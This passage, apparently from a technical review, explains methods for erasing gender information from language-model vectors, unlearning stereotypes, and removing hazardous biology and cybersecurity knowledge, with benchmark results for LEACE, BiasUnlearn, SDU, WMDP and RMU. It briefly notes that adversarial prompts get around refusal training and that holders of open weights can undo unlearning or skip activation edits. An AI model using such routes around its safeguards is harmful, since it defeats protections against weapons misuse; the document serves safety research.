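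Some of this closeness doesn't reflect prejudice. Bolukbasi and colleagues had pointed out that "mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male but belong together anyway, and a clustering test can't separate that kind of similarity from prejudice. The 92.5% figure is therefore good evidence that gender information remained, which is what matters if the aim was to erase it, but it doesn't measure how much bias remained. As with the Harry Potter model, the debiased embeddings passed a test that measured the same property the method was built to change.

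### From hundreds of directions back to one

A classifier can find gender directions that a single hand-picked one misses. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, trained a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors. A linear classifier multiplies each number in a vector by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a cut-off, so its weights form a direction. The researchers projected that direction out of the vectors, trained a new classifier on what was left, and repeated the process until a new classifier could no longer predict gender. They called this method iterative nullspace projection.

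On word embeddings, 35 rounds of removal reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from 100% to 49.3%. In the clustering test, the overlap between clusters and gender fell from 100% (a perfect match) to 0.31%. Removing ten learned directions reduced the classifier's accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten differences between hand-picked pairs reduced it only to 80.7%. But a small neural network could still recover gender with 85.0% accuracy after the full procedure. Professions also kept many of their old neighbours, and the correlation between a profession's original bias and the bias of its neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

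Ravfogel and colleagues also tried the method on BERT, a language model from Google that computes a vector for each text instead of looking words up in a table. They used 393,423 short biographies from the web, labelled with the subject's gender and one of 28 professions. A classifier trained on BERT's vectors tends to identify a profession more accurately for the gender that dominates it. The method reduced the average size of this gap between men and women from 0.184 to 0.095, but accuracy in predicting professions also fell, from 80.9% to 75.2%. It took 300 rounds, each removing a direction from vectors of only 768 numbers.

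Most of those rounds may have been unnecessary. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) projected out a single direction, the difference between the average vectors of the two groups. For word embeddings, this was about as effective as 35 rounds of the iterative method at stopping linear classifiers from predicting gender, and it changed the words' neighbours less.

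### The LEACE theorem

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved why the averages are what counts. Let X be the vector of a randomly chosen text and Z its class, for example whether it is about a woman or a man. A linear predictor computes b + WX, with fixed numbers b and W, and a constant one ignores X. The theorem is that

no linear predictor of Z has a lower expected loss than the best constant one ⇔ E[X | Z = i] = E[X] for every class i.

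A linear classifier learns nothing about gender, whichever convex loss it is trained with, exactly when the average vector is the same for every class. A convex loss curves upwards, like the logarithmic loss used in ordinary training.

Suppose every class has the same average vector. A linear predictor's average prediction for a class is its prediction for the class's average vector, so its average prediction is the same for every class. With a convex loss, the average loss over a class is never lower than the loss of that average prediction. The predictor can therefore do no better than giving this one prediction every time.

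For the reverse, take two classes and let p be the share of texts in class 1. The best constant guess under logarithmic loss is p. Starting from there, the slope of the expected loss with respect to the weights is

E[(p − Z) X] = p (E[X] − E[X | Z = 1]).

If the averages differ, the slope of the loss at the constant predictor is not zero, so a small step downhill gives a linear predictor with lower loss. Therefore, if no linear predictor beats the constant one, the averages must be equal.

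LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the averages equal while moving the vectors as little as possible on average. With two classes whose average vectors differ by δ, its formula reduces to

r(x) = x − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ,

where μ is the average of all vectors and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. The fraction is a linear estimate of how far x leans towards one class, and LEACE moves x back along δ by that much.

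Four invented biographies, each represented by two numbers, illustrate the effect. The average is (2, 0) for the women and (−2, 0) for the men, so the difference δ is (4, 0). The two numbers are uncorrelated in this example, so the formula only sets the first to zero.

| Biography | Before LEACE | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Woman A | (2, 3) | (0, 3) |
| Woman B | (2, −3) | (0, −3) |
| Man A | (−2, 1) | (0, 1) |
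| Man B | (−2, −1) | (0, −1) |

Before the change, the sign of the first number identifies the gender for every vector. Afterwards, the men's and women's averages are both (0, 0), and a logistic regression (a standard linear classifier) trained on the four vectors would give each a 50% chance of being a woman's. But the theorem applies to loss, not accuracy, and the linear rule "call it a woman if the second number is above 2" still sorts three of the four correctly.

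In the biographies test with BERT, LEACE reduced logistic regression to chance accuracy at predicting gender. Accuracy at predicting professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap between men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084. However, when Belrose and colleagues retrained the profession classifier on the erased vectors, its accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap rose to 0.158.

### What equal averages leave readable

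That rebound is surprising for a linear classifier. It probably occurs because equal averages over all texts can hide unequal averages within a profession. Suppose erasure leaves one number for each person's text. Three female nurses have the value 1 and one female surgeon has 3, while one male nurse has 0 and three male surgeons have 2. The average is 1.5 for both genders, but anyone who knows the profession can tell the gender from the number.

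He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that this problem is unavoidable when gender and profession are associated. In the same example, suppose women and men had equal values within each profession, n for nurses and s for surgeons. Equal overall averages would then require 3n + s = n + 3s, so n = s, and the number would no longer distinguish nurses from surgeons. Their experiments were on images, and after LEACE, attributes stayed readable within groups in all four general-purpose vision models they tested on photographs of faces. They recommend erasing the difference inside each group and accepting that the group itself reveals something about the erased attribute. Ravfogel and colleagues noticed the same problem with nurses in 2020 and trained each of their classifiers on biographies from a single profession.

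The guarantee also doesn't cover non-linear classifiers. In the table of four biographies, the absolute value of the second number is 3 for the women and 1 for the men, so a rule that ignores the sign identifies everyone's gender. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tested several earlier erasure methods on BERT's biography vectors. Even after the most thorough of these, non-linear classifiers predicted gender 8 to 14 points better than chance. Their own method repeatedly transforms the vectors to reduce a measure of statistical dependence that includes non-linear patterns. It brought gender prediction down to chance, but made profession prediction considerably less accurate.

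Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, have since reduced that loss. They train one network to compress a vector and another to reconstruct it from the compressed version and the gender label. A penalty discourages dependence between the compressed version and gender. Since the label supplies the gender, the compressed version only needs to hold everything else. On BERT, gender accuracy fell to about 56%, roughly chance, while profession accuracy was about 74%. At the same level of erasure, profession accuracy was 56% to 61% with the method of Akbari and colleagues. On vectors from a small Llama model, profession accuracy was about 81%, but gender accuracy was still about 63%.

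These results are good, but the proof assumes that gender is independent of all the information to be preserved, which isn't true of professions. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that without this independence, no method can both erase gender perfectly and preserve everything else perfectly. They report that small violations of the assumption did little harm in simulations. In 2023, Belrose and colleagues conjectured that no practical method could stop every non-linear classifier from recovering a concept without damaging the vectors, unless someone knows in detail how the data arose. Chance-level scores from a few classifiers do not refute this conjecture, since other classifiers might still recover gender.

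The model itself can recover gender after erasure, because each layer applies a non-linear transformation to the previous layer's activations. Two simple artificial neurons can turn 3 and −3 into 3, and 1 and −1 into 1, which would make gender linearly readable again one layer after its erasure. Gender information can also return in ordinary models. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) describes encoder models, the family that includes BERT, that first suppress gender information and then encode it strongly in their last layers.

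Belrose and colleagues therefore apply LEACE at every layer in order, fitting each eraser to activations that the earlier erasers have already changed. They tested this on parts of speech, such as noun and verb, rather than gender. In the 7-billion-weight LLaMA, erasing this information raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. This shows that the model relied heavily on part-of-speech information, which is useful to researchers, but so much added error would be unacceptable in a product.

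### Knowing about gender and being biased by it

A model needs to know about gender to match a pronoun to the right person, write correct French, and avoid recommending a prostate examination to a woman. The LEACE theorem does not distinguish this knowledge from a stereotype, because both contribute to the difference between the averages.

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, try to separate stereotypes from facts with a method called SPLICE. It equalises the averages as LEACE does, but also preserves the covariance between the vectors and a chosen label, such as grammatical gender. They report that it removed stereotypes while keeping related factual information. They also prove that preserving the covariance makes no difference if someone later retrains a linear classifier without regularisation (a penalty on large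 weights). It can matter for a language model, where retraining the last layer usually takes too much computation. Someone still has to decide which associations are facts and supply labels for them.

A probe can sometimes detect a concept in a model's activations even though the concept doesn't affect the model's answers. *It's How You Ask* (2026) reports that a probe could partly identify the gender of the name at the end of a message from the activations of Llama-3.2-3B, with a score of 0.717. Changing the name had no effect on the model's answers, but they did change with the writer's style, features of which the probe identified with a score of 0.988. Erasing the gender of names from this model would have lowered the probe's score for gender without changing the biased behaviour.

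In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models whether to interview job applicants whose CVs differed only in signs of race or gender. Instructions not to discriminate worked in simple tests, but when the prompt included realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female applicants.

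The researchers then computed a race direction and a gender direction at each layer from a separate set of artificial scenarios. While the model read a CV, they moved its activations along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups. The gaps fell below 2.5% in every case and usually below 1%. This also worked when membership of a college's alumni network was the only clue to race. Scores on MMLU, the general-knowledge exam, fell by less than 0.5% for Gemma-2 and Mistral-24B and by 1% to 3.7% for the Gemma-3 models. Setting the component along each direction to zero, as in the original projection, left some models unable to give a valid answer, probably because zero can be far from any value the model normally computes.

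This is the best evidence that editing a direction can reduce discrimination in a modern language model. It doesn't show that the model has lost the concept, though reducing discrimination in hiring may not require that. The edit doesn't change the weights that compute race and gender, so anyone with an open-weight model can run it without the edit.

Making the change permanent requires training the weights, either on stereotyped sentences or on the activations themselves. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used the second approach on hazardous knowledge, training a model to remove the component of its activations along a chosen direction whenever it read a text from the forget set. With a "truth" direction, the open-weight model Zephyr-7B's score on the WMDP questions about biology and cybersecurity fell from 54.4% to 32.9%. As the researchers had predicted, the model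 also became less truthful, with its score on a multiple-choice test of avoiding common misconceptions falling from 39.0% to 26.1%.

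## Gender stereotypes: training a model out of them

Training a stereotype out of a model's weights means correcting a skewed preference between continuations, since there is no false statement to delete. For example, a model might give "nurse" a probability of 0.06 after "The woman works as a" and 0.01 after "The man works as a". Training should bring these two probabilities together.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, define success in much the same way. Take two contexts, x₁ and x₂, that differ only in the group they mention, G₁ or G₂. For every neutral word w, the debiased model should satisfy

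p(w | x₁, G₁) = p(w | x₂, G₂).

The equation constrains only the model's predictions, so unlike erasing a gender direction, it lets the model keep representing gender internally. It doesn't fix the shared probability, so a model that never produced "nurse" would satisfy it. It also doesn't take into account how many nurses are women, because it describes how a model ought to behave when the text gives no clue. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) gives an example from the language model ALBERT, which strongly favoured "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor. Debiasing narrowed both gaps considerably.

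### Scoring a preference

Nobody can check the equation for every word and context, so researchers use collections of test sentences. One of these, StereoSet (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2021), covers gender, profession, race and religion. Each item has a context and three possible continuations. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) gives an example with the context "My neighbor is Hispanic." The stereotyped continuation is "He doesn't speak English", the anti-stereotyped one is "He went to college and is a teacher", and the unrelated one is "Dogs have funny tails."

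The stereotype score S is the percentage of items in which the model gives the stereotyped continuation a higher probability than the anti-stereotyped one. A score of 50 counts as unbiased. A score of 0 is as bad as 100, since it means that the model always prefers the anti-stereotype. The language modelling score L is the percentage of items in which the model prefers a meaningful continuation to the unrelated one, and here 100 is ideal. A combined score multiplies the two:

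ICAT = L × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

A model with an L of 92 and an S of 65 scores 92 × 35 / 50, or 64.4, while a model that guesses at random scores 50.

The stereotype score ignores how far apart the two probabilities are, so 0.51 and 0.49 count the same as 0.99 and 0.01. A model can also score 50 by being strongly biased one way in half of the items and strongly biased the other way in the rest.

CrowS-Pairs, which Nangia and colleagues published in 2020, has 1,508 pairs of nearly identical sentences about nine kinds of bias. One sentence in each pair expresses a stereotype about a disadvantaged group and the other contradicts it. The target score is again 50.

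### How BiasUnlearn works

BiasUnlearn, a method from Liu and colleagues, uses stereotyped sentences from StereoSet as the forget set and their anti-stereotyped counterparts as the retain set. Training changes a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and leaves the original weights unchanged.

To lower the probability of the stereotyped sentences, the method uses negative preference optimization (NPO), the loss that Zhang and colleagues designed to avoid the collapse caused by gradient ascent. They derived it from a common way of training chat models, direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers by making the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. Dropping the preferred answer from the DPO formula leaves their loss, (2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)^β), where p and p₀ are now the current and original probabilities of a stereotyped text and β is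 a constant. Its gradient is the one that gradient ascent would use, multiplied by

W = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β).

At the start p equals p₀, so W is 1 and the first step is the same as in gradient ascent. With β = 1, W falls to 0.18 when p is a tenth of p₀, and to 0.02 when p is a hundredth of p₀. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple logistic-regression model, the weights' distance from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO.

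This makes NPO steadier, but it doesn't determine when training should stop. W depends only on how far the stereotyped sentence's probability has fallen, not on the probability of its anti-stereotyped counterpart. Suppose the stereotyped sentence starts with a probability of 0.08 and its counterpart with 0.01. When the stereotyped sentence has also fallen to 0.01, W is still 0.22, so training keeps lowering its probability and the model begins to prefer the anti-stereotype.

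The retention term is ordinary training on the anti-stereotyped sentences, which raises their probability. It keeps the model fluent, but it also shifts the preference in the same direction as the forgetting term, so the reversal happens sooner. Each training step uses 28 retained sentences for every 4 forgotten ones. A third term penalises changes in the model's predictions on unrelated sentences, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The forgetting and retention terms each have a weight of 0.4 in the total loss, and the KL term has a weight of 0.2.

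Liu and colleagues added two defences against reversal. They mix a small number of anti-stereotyped sentences into the forget set, so training both raises and lowers the probability of those sentences. They also monitor the stereotype score on separate items, and when the score for one type of bias drops below 50, they swap the forget and retain sets for that type. The model then forgets anti-stereotypes and retains stereotypes until the balance returns. The monitoring is rough because it uses only 50 items per type, and a balanced model would usually score anywhere from about 36 to 64 on them by chance.

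### Scores for four models

Liu and colleagues tested BiasUnlearn on two sizes of GPT-2 and on two larger open-weight models. They trained on StereoSet's published test set and tested on its development set.

| Model | StereoSet, gender | StereoSet, all four types | Language modelling score | CrowS-Pairs, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 65.58 → 52.44 | 62.74 → 50.83 | 92.21 → 92.01 | 59.16 → 52.31 |
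| GPT-2 Large | 65.29 → 53.90 | 64.26 → 50.62 | 92.49 → 92.23 | 59.16 → 52.96 |
| Mistral-7B | 69.83 → 51.40 | 65.19 → 49.92 | 92.26 → 90.84 | 62.98 → 51.15 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.29 → 54.69 | 67.69 → 51.71 | 94.08 → 93.68 | 60.31 → 49.62 |

These improvements are large, and the models lost very little language ability. BiasEdit, an earlier method that edits weights directly, also brought the stereotype scores near 50, but it lowered the language modelling score by 13.56 points on Mistral-7B and by 26.07 on Llama 3.

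The CrowS-Pairs results are encouraging because BiasUnlearn did not train on those sentences. But Liu and colleagues tested a different saved version of each model on CrowS-Pairs than on StereoSet, reasoning that the two benchmarks differ too much. The table therefore doesn't show that any single version was balanced on both.

The average over four types can also be misleading. Simply training GPT-2 Large on the anti-stereotyped sentences gave a combined score of 91.09, compared with 91.08 for BiasUnlearn. But this simple training raised the model's gender score from 65.29 to 67.07, an increase partly hidden in the average because the race score had fallen below 50.

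Liu and colleagues also tested GPT-2 Large after 1,000 training steps with parts of the method removed one at a time. Without the retention term, the language modelling score fell from 92.95 to 57.72, close to random guessing, so NPO evidently delays collapse without preventing it. The stereotype score fell to 43.14 without the KL term and to 44.72 without the mixed-in sentences, which means the bias had reversed. None of these experiments removed the swapping, so it's hard to tell how much it contributes. Some mechanism like it does seem necessary, because when the researchers trained Llama 3 with DPO on the same data, the stereotype score kept falling as training went on, and a developer would have had to stop at exactly the right moment.

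An adapter trained on the base version of Llama 3 also worked when Liu and colleagues attached it to the chat version, lowering the gender score from 68.15 to 51.64. For Mistral, the score fell from 72.16 to 57.27. They conclude that models acquire these biases in their original training and that later chat training leaves them in place.

### Whether unlearning one bias lowers others

BiasUnlearn targets four types of bias together. In *Towards Transfer Unlearning*, Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2024) targeted only gender bias and measured the effect on other types. They collected hate speech against women, had GPT-4 pick out the toxic or biased words, and applied gradient ascent to those words in GPT-2 for 50 steps. The gender score fell from 58.40 to 56.11 on CrowS-Pairs and from 63.14 to 61.18 on StereoSet. The scores for race and religion also fell, by 2.6 to 3.8 points, while the language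 modelling score dropped from 91.24 to 89.89.

The biases that Lu and colleagues had not targeted fell slightly more than the one they had targeted. They suggest that words such as "women" and "Black" have similar representations because both occur in texts about discrimination, so a change to one affects the other. GPT-2 may also have become less likely to produce insults of any kind. The samples are also small. CrowS-Pairs has 105 pairs on religion, so the 3.81-point drop there amounts to four pairs.

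Chand and colleagues found that treating one type of bias often worsened a model's scores on others. They applied four techniques to ten models, targeting one type of bias at a time and measuring all four types. The ICAT score fell significantly in 31.5% of the measurements on untreated types, and rose significantly on the treated type in only 20.6% of cases. The techniques were prompting, editing weights, and two ways of projecting a bias direction out of the activations, so this isn't direct evidence about unlearning. ICAT also falls when a model becomes less fluent. Still, one positive result on GPT-2 is a weak basis for expecting that unlearning gender stereotypes will reduce other prejudices. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that BiasUnlearn doesn't fully separate related biases such as race and religion.

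### Biased answers and the ability to reason

Another benchmark, BBQ, consists of questions about two people. In one item, a man and a woman interview an engineering candidate, and the question is which of them was unable to ask technical questions. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. Llama 3's chat version chose the woman before BiasUnlearn and gave the right answer afterward. Other BBQ items do include enough information to answer.

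*Disentangling Biased Knowledge from Reasoning in Large Language Models via Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2025) uses BBQ's biased answers as its forget set. Its method, selective disentanglement unlearning (SDU), first trains a copy of the model on the biased answers and marks the weights with the largest gradients. It flips some of the marks at random to avoid relying too closely on particular examples. It then trains the original model on fair answers, measures how the model's activations differ between fair and biased answers, and calculates a correction that it applies only to the marked weights.

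| Method | Mistral-7B, BBQ accuracy | Mistral-7B, average on six reasoning tests | Mixtral-8x7B, BBQ accuracy | Mixtral-8x7B, average on six reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.33% | 52.61% | 45.29% | 62.15% |
| Gradient ascent | 89.18% | 35.06% | 91.27% | 45.08% |
| Fine-tuning on fair answers | 83.35% | 50.53% | 90.13% | 59.13% |
| SDU | 90.94% | 50.93% | 94.51% | 59.83% |

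The averages for Mistral-7B imply that SDU improves reasoning by about 45%, rather than the 62.6% claimed in the abstract. That improvement is only relative to gradient ascent, which had badly damaged the model. Plain fine-tuning on fair answers, which involves no unlearning, is a stronger baseline. SDU beats it on BBQ by 7.6 points for Mistral-7B and 4.4 for Mixtral, with slightly better reasoning in both cases.

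Much of the rise in BBQ accuracy may not reflect the loss of a stereotype. When the text contained the answer, the original Mistral-7B got only 42.69% of the questions right, and guessing among the three options would give 33%. The model probably did so poorly on these simple reading questions because it struggled with the format of the test, and any training on BBQ answers would help with that. The researchers list as a limitation that they tested for bias only on BBQ, which also supplied their training data.

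A simpler approach fine-tunes a copy of the model on biased text and then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model's weights. *Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models through Unlearning* (2024) reports that this lowered the bias score of LLaMA-2 7B by 11.8%. In the SDU experiments, the same technique raised Mistral-7B's BBQ accuracy only to 54.39%.

### Asking indirectly

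All of these tests name the group, but models can behave differently when the group is only implied. In *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions about People Based on Their Dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave models texts in African American English and in standard American English and asked about the writers. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical trials, were more likely to convict them and to sentence them to death. Training with human feedback had made the models' open statements about Black people more positive but had not removed the prejudice against the dialect.

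Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations*, adapted a psychological test of implicit bias. They asked models to pair names, such as typically male and female ones, with lists of words, or to decide which of two people suited a role. Eight models that developers had trained to avoid open prejudice still made stereotyped pairings and choices.

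Names are an imperfect hint because they can suggest gender, religion and region at once. In *ImplicitBBQ*, Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026) therefore rewrote BBQ questions about "Person A" and "Person B", adding details such as a beard or wrinkles. They kept only details that most human annotators linked to the same group. On a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 means always choosing the stereotype, eight open-weight models averaged 0.05 when the text named the groups and 0.31 when it only hinted at them. Irrelevant details, such as a blue pen, had no such effect. Gender was the least affected category, with several models near zero, but Llama 3.3 70B still scored 0.38 on it.

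These three studies tested models that had been through ordinary safety training, not models that had unlearned a stereotype. No published study appears to have repeated the dialect or association tests after unlearning, so unlearned models may not fail in the same way. But BiasUnlearn trains on sentences that name the groups, so there is no particular reason to expect it to affect a prejudice triggered by dialect.

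Tests of unlearned models that change the form of the question without hiding the group have had mixed results. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 judge text written by Llama 3's chat version before and after BiasUnlearn. The share of biased text about gender fell from 50% to 25% when the model continued a passage, but only from 22% to 21% when it replied in a conversation. In longer conversations, some of which tried to mislead the model or get around its safety training, the share fell from 68% to 45%, not counting refusals. Training on pairs of sentences therefore affects what the model writes freely, but much of the bias remains.

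Makovska, Zakharchenko and Ostafiichuk (2026) report less favourable results in *WarBias*, an independent test of BiasUnlearn on stereotypes about veterans and internally displaced people, such as the claim that displaced people damage rented housing. They trained 24 adapters, one for each combination of two groups, two languages and six models. The stereotype score on claims that the training had not covered fell in every case, and significantly in 20. But all but four of the adapted models ended further from 50 than they had started, and some had started below it. On Ukrainian sentences about veterans, Gemma-3-12B's score fell from 77.5 to 26.6. Swapping the sets should prevent this kind of reversal, but it's unclear whether Makovska and colleagues did so.

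They also asked the models questions that the text did not answer, without allowing "not enough information" as a response. For English questions about displaced people, Llama-3.1-8B gave the stereotyped answer 63.6% of the time before unlearning and 61.9% afterwards, although its stereotype score on sentences about the same group fell by 35.8 points. These stereotypes are not about gender, but the result is good evidence of form-dependence, because a large change in which sentences the model preferred hardly affected which person it chose.

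### Whether the benchmark sentences measure enough

*Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez et al., 2021) examined StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and two similar benchmarks and found many faulty items. The sentence meant to counter a stereotype may state a fact or say something irrelevant about the group, and for many items it is unclear how a model should behave. The example about the Hispanic neighbour has this kind of fault because being a teacher is not the opposite of speaking no English. A model's preference between the two could reflect the wording, or how common each statement is, as much as any stereotype about Hispanic people.

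Sentence length is a further problem, because longer sentences tend to have lower probabilities whatever they are about. Each extra token multiplies the total by another probability. In WarBias, the sentence that counters the stereotype is longer in 84% of items. When Makovska and colleagues compared the total probabilities of the sentences, the six models seemed to prefer the stereotype in 78% to 94% of items. When they averaged over tokens, the figure was between 15% and 63%. To correct for length, they compare each sentence with a copy that has "people" in place of the group, and score only the difference that naming the group makes.

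These criticisms make a score of 50 weak evidence that a model is unbiased, since an equally reasonable calculation might give 30 or 80. They matter less for comparing one model before and after training, because the faulty items and the sentence lengths stay the same. BiasUnlearn clearly changed all four models. But it trained them on StereoSet sentences of the same kind as the test sentences, by the same writers and with the same faults, so some of the improvement could come from learning patterns specific to the benchmark.

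## Hazardous biology and cybersecurity: the WMDP test and the RMU method

After unlearning, a model should score halfway between two opposite errors on a test of stereotypes, but no better than guessing on a test of weapons knowledge. It also matters more for weapons whether a method removes the knowledge or only suppresses it, because people may work hard to recover it.

The best-known attempt to unlearn hazardous knowledge is described in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). The paper introduced a test of this knowledge and a method for unlearning it. It came from a large group that included researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, and the data company Scale AI.

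Developers' main safeguard at the time was to train models to refuse harmful requests, but adversarial prompts can get around this. Developers could also leave hazardous texts out of the original training data, but a customer allowed to fine-tune the model could put the information back. A company that keeps its model's weights private can apply unlearning after any fine-tuning, just before people use the model. This doesn't protect open-weight models, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with the weights could easily reintroduce the removed knowledge.

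### Questions close to the danger

AI companies and governments already had tests for dangerous abilities, but they kept them private, and each test covered only a few routes to harm. Publishing a thorough list of questions and answers about weapons would help people build them. The questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) therefore cover knowledge that leads up to dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms part of it. Li and colleagues hoped that a model without this knowledge would also lack the more dangerous knowledge that they could not publish.

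Academics and technical consultants first worked out how an attacker might proceed. For cybersecurity, they used four stages, from gathering information about a target to keeping control of a computer after breaking in. They then wrote multiple-choice questions about what an attacker might need to know along the way, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The work cost more than $200,000.

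The WMDP test has 3,668 questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Of the cybersecurity questions, 1,242 are about finding weaknesses in software and preparing to exploit them, which is often the hardest stage of an attack, and only 20 are about gathering information.

Li and colleagues dropped questions that experts flagged as too sensitive. Two more experts reviewed every biology and chemistry question, and lawyers checked the collection against US export controls. The screening removed 122 biology questions, which the researchers kept as a private test.

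One objection is that a lack of knowledge may not be what holds back a would-be attacker, who also needs equipment and materials. Li and colleagues reply that laboratory automation and outsourcing may make these easier to get, and that some kinds of knowledge help people get them. That seems a reasonable argument for testing models for such knowledge, but it shows little about how much removing the knowledge would reduce the risk.

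### What a score of 25% means

Each question has four options, and the model's answer is whichever of the letters A to D it rates most probable. Guessing gives 25% on average. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, its expected score is

k + (1 − k) / 4.

A score of 63.7% would then mean that the model can answer about 52% of the questions without guessing, and a score of 31.2% that it can answer about 8%. This conversion is rough, because a model can often rule out one or two options even when it can't identify the correct one.

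According to Li and colleagues, a model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a workable plan. They argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to be of much help, but this assumes the score reflects everything in the model. A model that always picks the same letter or produces only nonsense would also score about 25%.

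*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that redirects a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. Zephyr-7B's score on the cybersecurity questions fell from 43.10% to 26.47%, while its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, fell only from 58.90% to 58.05%. The weights still contained all the knowledge, so a score near 25% doesn't by itself show that knowledge has been removed.

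### RMU, step by step

Li and colleagues called their method Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). They applied it to biology and cybersecurity but not to chemistry, where they were less sure the benefit would justify the damage to the model's other abilities.

The forget set for biology was the scientific papers that the question writers had used, and the one for cybersecurity was passages from the code-sharing site GitHub that a language model had rated as relevant. The retain set was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Li and colleagues did not train on the WMDP questions because they wanted unlearning from limited examples to extend to a whole field. However, the biology papers contain the material behind many of the questions, which weakens a low biology score as evidence that the unlearning extended that far.

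The procedure starts with two copies of the model, one frozen and one to be trained. The researchers pick a fairly early layer, the seventh in Zephyr-7B and Mixtral-8x7B and the fifteenth in Yi-34B, another open-weight model. They then draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each number in the layer's activations and rescale the resulting vector to length one. This vector, u, stays the same throughout training. Multiplying it by a constant c gives the target.

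Let h(t) be the activations that the changing model computes at the chosen layer for a token t, and h₀(t) those of the frozen copy. The forget loss is

L_forget = average over tokens t in hazardous texts of ‖h(t) − c·u‖².

It falls as the activations for hazardous text approach the target, whatever the text is about. The retain loss is

L_retain = average over tokens t in ordinary texts of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖².

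It penalises any change in the activations for ordinary text. Training minimises the sum

L = L_forget + α · L_retain,

where α sets how strongly the method protects ordinary text. In an invented model with only two activations per token, let u be (0.6, 0.8) and c be 10, so the target is (6, 8). A hazardous token with activations (3, −1) adds 3² + 9² = 90 to the forget loss. An ordinary token whose activations have drifted from (2, 1) to (2.1, 0.9) adds only 0.02 to the retain loss. But Li and colleagues set α to 1,200 for Zephyr-7B, which turns the 0.02 into 24, so even small changes to ordinary text are expensive.

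Training changes weights only in the chosen layer and the two before it, and only in their feed-forward parts, where Li and colleagues expected most of the knowledge to be. To unlearn both fields, it alternates between biology and cybersecurity updates. The longest runs they tried had 500 updates.

The random target replaced a more intuitive one. The first version of the method, called CUT, steered activations on hazardous text in the direction typical of a novice. The Center for AI Safety reported on its web page *The WMDP Benchmark* that CUT reduced WMDP scores to chance. But further experiments showed that the direction hardly mattered. CUT worked because it made the activations much larger, and later layers could not process them properly. A random direction worked equally well and was simpler.

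Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) explained the effect mathematically in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*. Steering the activations lowers the model's confidence in its next token, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers. They also found that RMU works less well in middle and later layers. Their remedy, Adaptive RMU, replaces the fixed c with a multiple of the length of the original activations, according to *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025).

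### Results on three models

Li and colleagues reported the following percentages before and after RMU.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| WMDP, chemistry (not a target) | 45.8 → 45.8 | 58.6 → 55.4 | 55.2 → 54.7 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
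| MMLU, college biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| MMLU, virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| MMLU, college computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
| MMLU, computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

Biology scores dropped sharply, and the chemistry scores show that the method did not make the models worse at all technical questions. All three models kept some biology knowledge, since they scored above the 22.6% to 27.4% range that guessing would usually produce on 1,273 questions. Cybersecurity scores fell less, but they started closer to the level expected from guessing.

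Three earlier unlearning methods did much worse than RMU on Zephyr-7B. SCRUB, the best of them in biology, reduced the biology score only to 43.8% and lowered MMLU to 51.2%. Two of the three, including SCRUB, came from work on image classification, so they were not especially strong baselines.

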